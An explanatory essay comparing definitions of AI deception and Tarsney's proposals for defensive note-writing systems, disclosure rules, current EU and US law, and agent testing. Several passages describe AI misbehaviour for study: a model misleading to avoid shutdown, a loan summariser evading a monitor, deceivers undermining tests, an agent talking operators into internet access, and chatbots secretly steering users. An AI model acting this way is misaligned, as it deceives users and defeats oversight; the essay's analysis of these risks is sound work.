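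In the AI version, several forum posts claim that there is a seahorse emoji, but there is none. An LLM trained on those posts represents the claim as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks, it says that the emoji exists and links to one of the posts. This answer is also deceptive on Tarsney's account, although it matches the model's own representation of the facts.

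Thormann proposes a definition of strategic deception based on simplified beliefs and desires. These are internal states that together produce behavior that tends to bring about the desired result if the belief is true, and that can combine in different ways to produce different behavior. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe something false that it believes to be false, and does so because it desires her to believe it and believes that its behavior will have this effect. Even a thermostat can have simplified beliefs and desires about the temperature, but it cannot deceive anyone because it has no beliefs about what others believe. Thormann argues that the definition matches how researchers use the term, since they generally exclude hallucinations and learned reflexes.

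Tarsney could accept both verdicts. Mary did mislead John, and if the model had given a wrong dose of medicine instead of inventing an emoji, the patient would need protection regardless of what the model represented as true. Thormann concedes that Tarsney defines deceptive statements, not strategic deception, and argues only that the definition can't easily be extended to strategic deception.

But the distinction also matters to Tarsney. When he discusses safeguards in the preprint, he describes hallucination as a capabilities problem, which should lessen as models improve, and deception as an alignment problem, which is likely to get worse. Yet by his definition, a hallucination is deceptive if people believe it. He needs another way to tell the two apart if he wants to predict which problems will grow.

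Thormann also argues that the definition produces false positives when we use it to judge risk. A system that represents what its listener believes can tailor a lie to her, so it is more likely to succeed than one that misleads people through errors or reflexes. Thormann accepts Tarsney's point that a persuasive system is dangerous whatever happens inside it, but thinks strategic deception is a better sign that a system is persuasive. Tarsney comes close to granting this when he allows that intentions can be useful evidence.

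Suppose two models each mislead people in 5 percent of test conversations. One makes scattered mistakes, while the other misleads only when an honest answer would lead its operators to shut it down. Their average scores are the same, but most operators would worry far more about the second model and want to know why it misleads people.

Thormann's definition can miss dangerous systems too. A fundraising system might learn by trial and error which of 1,000 messages brings in the most money from each type of donor. It could mislead millions of people without representing what any of them believes, and so without wanting them to believe something false.

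### Degrees of deception

Other researchers seek a middle ground between Tarsney's focus on effects and Thormann's focus on internal states. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) first requires, at minimum, that a system can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Thormann explains that a "goal" here is only a useful way to explain or predict behavior. Dung then compares systems on skillfulness, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and situational awareness. An evaluator could use this profile to distinguish a system that flatters users clumsily from one that can detect when people are testing it.

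In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect's camouflage is passive deception. They call it conditioned deception when a dog whines to go out and then plays in the garden, since it may have learned the trick without thinking about its owner's beliefs. A poker player's bluff is complex deception, because she acts on what she expects her opponent to think. They want detectors for this last kind, partly because developers can measure flattery and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver might undermine the tests.

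It is often hard to tell whether a misleading statement comes from a plan to deceive or from a reflex. Researchers discuss a model that summarized loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from disfavored groups more critically. This might have been a plan to fool the monitor, but they suspect it was merely a reflex. On Tarsney's account we don't need to know which it was, because a loan officer who relied on the summaries could misjudge the applicants in either case.

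A survey by Boyuan Chen, Sitong Fang and colleagues, *AI Deception* (2025), which shares its title with Park and colleagues' paper, suggests a way to separate error from deception without looking for intentions. The authors treat a repeated falsehood as deception if it meets three conditions:

- The system produces it more often when it is more useful to the system.
- It recurs reliably in similar situations.
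- Experiments show that it changes what people believe and do, to the system's benefit.

The seahorse answer would probably fail the first condition, since the model would give it whether or not it gained anything. If so, a test based on behavior can exclude at least some errors, contrary to what Thormann suggests. The survey's formal definition avoids attributing intentions to an AI, but it still attributes beliefs, because it requires the receiver's belief to differ from the signaler's own.

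### Choosing a definition for the job

Tarsney's definition works best for protecting audiences, because a hallucinated slander harms a reader as much as a planned one. It also covers selective truths, which a test for negligent falsehoods misses. Researchers looking for scheming systems need something closer to Thormann's definition or the idea of complex deception. Otherwise they could spend most of their time on hallucinations and train a detector that misses lies.

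Developers who write rules for a model have a different problem, because a model composing a reply cannot observe what its reader will believe after a week of research. It may, however, be able to check what it is trying to achieve. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude prohibits deliberately creating false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective framing. This fits Tarsney's view that literal truth is not enough, but unlike his account, the rule requires intention, so a sincere hallucination would not break it. The constitution's account of manipulation is closer to that of Kenton and colleagues, since it concerns techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign, much as Carroll and colleagues treat covertness.

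At present, what people knew or should have known matters most for blame. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for safety even when they describe a system as having intent. The idea of a negligent falsehood is useful here because it depends on what was feasible. If a company knows that its model invents crimes and attributes them to real people, and releases it without trying to fix the problem, we can blame the company without deciding whether the model meant any harm.

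## What would the standard require of AI companies and regulators?

Tarsney wants AI-generated content to come with a record of how it was produced and the context readers need to reach their own considered view. Other AI systems, which he calls defensive systems, would supply the context. He doesn't propose banning every misleading AI statement. The details below come from the preprint.

### Defensive systems

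A defensive system would detect misleading output from other AI systems and try to counteract it. If an AI-written car advertisement mentioned the maker's safety award, the system might add a note about a rival's better one. It could also track models and the organizations using them, and if a campaign regularly sent misleading messages, the system would eventually flag its messages as untrustworthy.

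To train such a system, developers would first find out what people conclude after researching a question at length. They would then show other people an AI statement with a note attached, and reward the system when the note brought readers closer to the researched view. For example, the message that oversold the new road raised a reader's credence to 0.95 when she would endorse 0.7. A note that lowered her credence to 0.75 would earn a larger reward than an alarming one that lowered it to 0.4. The research would be expensive, but Tarsney points out that developers would need to do it only once for each generation of AI. Alternatively, human evaluators could research the statements and score the notes for helpfulness.

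Tarsney thought in 2024 that LLMs were already fairly well suited to the job. He cites Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that LLMs could identify flaws in summaries, including summaries that people had written to mislead.

The first training method could give the system a high reward for a note that exaggerated a flaw in the traffic study, as long as the note brought the reader to 0.7. The system would then be manipulating people towards the right answer, which is the kind of paternalism Tarsney objects to. Under his definition, the note would be deceptive about the study, but the developers would notice only if they had also measured the reader's beliefs about the study. Evaluators who check the notes could catch some of these cases.

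Tarsney considers several ways to run defensive systems. Regulators could operate them and require their notes by law, perhaps funding them with a tax on the AI systems they oversee. He would want very strong assurances that the training was politically neutral, for example by having a random sample of the population provide the human feedback. AI companies could instead agree to attach notes from reputable outside organizations. The least intrusive option is for nonprofits to offer browser plug-ins, although the people who install them may be those who were already suspicious.

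### A prototype

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT tested something similar in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. About half used an ordinary chat interface. The others used one called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also labeled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and participants could click on these to see the manipulative phrase and the aim behind it.

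Belief in the claim that the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent smaller increase. DISARM had less effect on whether participants intended to follow the advice than on how ethical or reliable they thought the chatbot was.

DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's plan, which named a tactic before each reply. A browser plug-in wouldn't have access to that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other. An LLM classifier hardly agreed with either of them, so they gave up on that approach.

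The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot for comparison. People who have just read a warning might discount good advice as heavily as bad advice, and a defensive system that caused this would itself be deceptive on Tarsney's account. DISARM exposes tactics but doesn't supply missing facts, so the experiment tests only part of what he has in mind.

### The three disclosure rules

Defensive systems would work better if they knew where a statement came from. Some lawmakers already favor "bot or not" rules that require people to label AI-generated content. Tarsney would add three requirements, which he calls extreme transparency:

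- **"Which bot?"** The content identifies the exact model variant that produced it, so that a defensive system can spot patterns in that model's output.
- **"What prompt?"** The content carries the prompt, which shows whether someone asked the AI to mislead.
- **"Original output"** The content carries the model's full, unedited output, so that a campaign can't quote a trustworthy model selectively.

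A QR code could give readers and defensive systems access to all three. The rules work best together, because a campaign could train its own variant to mislead people in response to an innocent prompt. Developers may update their models too often for anyone to collect much evidence about each version. Tarsney therefore suggests giving evaluators access before release, or even requiring public test results for every variant, as with car safety tests.

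Enforcing the standard is difficult. Tarsney notes that developers had struggled to put hard-to-remove watermarks (hidden signals that show where text came from) even in 1,000-word essays, and that encoding a whole prompt in a few sentences of output might be impossible. He prefers record-keeping, in which AI companies would store prompts and outputs, compare suspicious text with their records, and cut off customers who repeatedly broke the rules.

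This depends on a company seeing the prompt. If people can download a model and run it on their own computers, they can alter it, and nobody else has a record of what they asked. Tarsney acknowledges that even minimal disclosure rules would then be much harder to enforce. Even when a company does keep records, a campaign worker could reword a message until it no longer matched the stored text. The records could also expose private information, such as a medical diagnosis that an employee might have included when asking an AI to help her write to her boss.

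### Minimal paternalism

Tarsney calls his approach "minimal paternalism". It relies on the traditional idea that the remedy for harmful speech is more speech, which assumes that people respond reasonably, or at least not disastrously, when they hear both sides. But it departs from that idea too, since speakers in a free marketplace of ideas can normally choose what to leave out and listeners can choose what not to hear. He thinks the rapid progress of AI may justify the departure, because misleading messages could do serious damage before rebuttals caught up or people learned to be skeptical.

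Tarsney is wary of governments or large technology companies adding critical notes to content they dislike. Notes on *all* AI-generated content seem much less objectionable to him, provided that the systems writing them are trained only to be helpful in their users' judgment. But even if every message gets a note, the note can favor one side through the facts it includes. The random sample he suggests would also tend to reproduce the views of most people in the country, so the notes might push a reader with unusual but well-considered views towards the majority.

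### What current law requires

The EU rule closest to Tarsney's definition is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, according to Holla's *The AI Act explained* (2025). The article, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, prohibits AI systems that influence people subliminally or through "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behavior. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies only if all these conditions are met, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*.

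The words "or the effect" bring the article close to Tarsney's standard, but "purposefully" seems to require intent, so a hallucination might not qualify. The harm condition excludes a buyer who ends up with a slightly worse car. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The article also doesn't protect someone who comes away with a distorted belief but makes no decision.

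According to the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Organizations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. The European Commission (2026) confirms that most of the Act's rules, and the powers to enforce them, apply from August 2, 2026, while systems already on the market had until December 2 to meet the marking requirements. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). These rules don't require anyone to disclose the prompt, and an editor can remove the need to label an article by reviewing it, even if it still misleads people.

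Tarsney cites California's SB 1001, which took effect in 2019, as an example of a law that requires labels on AI content, but the law is narrower. It prohibits using an undisclosed bot with intent to mislead people about its artificial identity, for the purpose of deceiving them in order to sell something or influence a vote. It doesn't cover text that an AI writes and a staff member posts from his own account. California's SB 942 is closer to a "Which bot?" rule. It requires large AI providers to embed their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier in AI-generated images, video and audio. A 2025 amendment set its start date as August 2, 2026. SB 942 doesn't cover text, which is Tarsney's main concern.

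In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 test, a business deceives consumers if something it says, does or leaves out would probably mislead a reasonable person about something material, meaning something that would probably affect her decisions (FTC 2016). The business need not intend to deceive. When an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC also considers that group's perspective, much as Tarsney considers the addressee. This test is probably the existing law closest to his definition. But it protects reasonable consumers, not everyone whom a message might mislead, and it applies only to commerce, so it would not cover campaign messages.

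| Rule | What it turns on | Where it falls short of Tarsney's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Purposeful technique, with the objective or effect of distorting behavior | Covers only significant harm; leaves out ordinary advertising |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure | Doesn't require the prompt or the original output |
| California SB 1001 | Intent, with disclosure as a defense | Covers only undisclosed bots in sales and elections |
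| California SB 942 | Disclosure | Leaves out text, prompts and original outputs |
| FTC deception test | Likely effect on reasonable consumers | Covers only commerce; requires no context or disclosure of prompts |
| FTC's proposed AI statement | Deliberate steering, unless the company discloses it | Leaves out hallucinations and most commercial or campaign persuasion |

### The FTC's proposal and its critics

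In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on how its test applies to AI, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It was still a proposal at the end of August. The FTC argues that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological aims. The law firm Steptoe explains that the proposal concerns deliberate steering and does not treat hallucinations alone as violations. Companies could avoid liability by disclosing clearly and persistently that their system puts certain objectives ahead of what users request or expect.

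Tarsney's definition would treat such a disclosure differently, because it depends on whether readers still end up further from the beliefs they would endorse. A notice that they ignore would not change that. The FTC's document cites one developer's finding that consumers accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90 percent of the time.

Critics dispute that the FTC could recognize an undistorted model. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that no neutral version of an LLM exists, because turning a raw model into a useful assistant always requires choosing which answers to prefer. They consider the proposal an unconstitutional attempt to make the government an arbiter of truth, and its disclaimers compelled speech. They warn that a future FTC could apply the same power to what models tell people about climate science or vaccines.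 The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the claim that removing discriminatory bias makes a system less accurate or deceives anyone. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) doubts that the FTC could find many false promises to prosecute, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic expressly warn that their models' outputs may be wrong.

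The first of these objections would apply even more strongly to defensive systems run by a regulator. The FTC's proposal would make companies admit that they had changed a model's answers, while Tarsney's strictest option would make them publish an official system's criticism of those answers. He could reply that his benchmark is what people conclude after research, not what officials believe, but officials would still choose the evidence, the questions and the people doing the research. The three disclosure rules look easier to defend, because a model's name and prompt are facts about where a message came from. Voluntary notes avoid the constitutional problem, since the First Amendment restricts only the government.

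### Is it easier to inform people than to mislead them?

Defensive systems will not help much if a more persuasive AI can talk people out of believing the notes. Tarsney thinks these systems could still compete because leading people towards beliefs and choices they would endorse is generally easier than leading them away. If someone would accept a claim after studying the evidence, a truthful speaker can show her the evidence and give her time, while anyone misleading her may need to keep information from her. Misleading people usually involves some falsehood, so a deceiver has to keep its story consistent, whereas true statements never contradict one another. Tarsney also observes that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets and that people make far more money by selling real goods than by scamming people.

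The first argument depends on readers having time, which they often don't. A voter who spends ten seconds on a text message may follow whichever side makes the more striking claim. Consistency does little to constrain an AI that talks to a million people separately, because each person sees only one version of the story. However, the records Tarsney wants companies to keep would let a defensive system compare the versions. Scams can also be profitable with a very low success rate. If a message deceives one reader in a thousand, sending it to ten million people deceives ten thousand.

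Experiments give his claim only partial support. In the study of conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, participants started out unsure, and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was about as good at raising their belief as at lowering it. If Tarsney is right and the evidence is mostly against these theories, lowering belief should have been easier. But the standard model raised belief much less when the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. This fits his point that misleading people is difficult without falsehoods, but it also suggests that the truthful side has an advantage mainly when someone stops the other side from lying. A defensive system cannot do that just by adding notes.

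Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found, in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards both correct and wrong answers in a quiz. This result counts against another of Tarsney's arguments, that superior intelligence doesn't make people irresistibly persuasive. He gives the example of Einstein, who could not persuade the world to abolish nuclear weapons. The example might even count against his main claim, since many people would presumably endorse abolition on reflection, and Einstein still could not persuade them.

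A defensive system has the practical advantage that it can respond last. The rebuttals in Costello and colleagues' first experiment more than reversed the increase in belief, but the researchers had already warned participants that the first AI had probably misled them. A defensive system would have to detect misleading statements without such a warning.

### AI agents

Tarsney extends the proposal to AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps and might mislead people for their own purposes. An agent might, for example, persuade its operators to give it internet access for an apparently harmless reason. He suggests letting a new agent communicate with only a few people at first, while a defensive system monitors the conversations. Someone would also have to prevent the agent from posing as a human, perhaps by routing all its messages through a system that adds a digital signature.

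Tarsney admits that any natural advantage in persuasion may not be enough here, because an agent might need to deceive people only once or twice to do lasting damage. He therefore thinks defensive systems should test agents before release, with some artificial advantages. The systems could have full information about the agent while it knew as little as possible about them. They could also run thousands of simulated scenarios, erasing the agent's memory after each. In one, the agent would meet what appeared to be a corruptible military officer, and the systems would check whether it took advantage of him.

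The preprint describes LLMs as mostly passive systems that answer questions and don't plan for the long term. Tarsney foresaw that people would build agents on top of them, but he expected the strongest AI systems to include relatively safe, non-agentic LLMs that could monitor riskier agents. This picture is out of date, because developers now train leading LLMs to carry out long tasks and sell them as agents. The 2025 survey by Boyuan Chen, Sitong Fang and colleagues describes deception as an empirically demonstrated risk in both language models and agents. Tarsney also wanted to give the defenders the advantage of keeping an AI ignorant of the date or of whom it is working for, which is hard to do with an agent that searches the web and reads its user's email.

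Developers could still train a separate system only to write notes, without giving it long tasks or access to tools. It might be weaker than the agents it monitored, so its usefulness would depend heavily on whether informing people is easier than misleading them. Tarsney claimed in the preprint that such systems can help even against more powerful agents. The published abstract omits this claim, and it is unclear whether he changed his mind.

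Companies that deploy agents may be liable whatever the answer. Zweifel-Keegan argued in *A view from DC* in October 2026 that consumer protection liability in the United States extends to what autonomous agents do. A company whose AI sales agent misled a customer could face a claim even if nobody had told the agent to do so.
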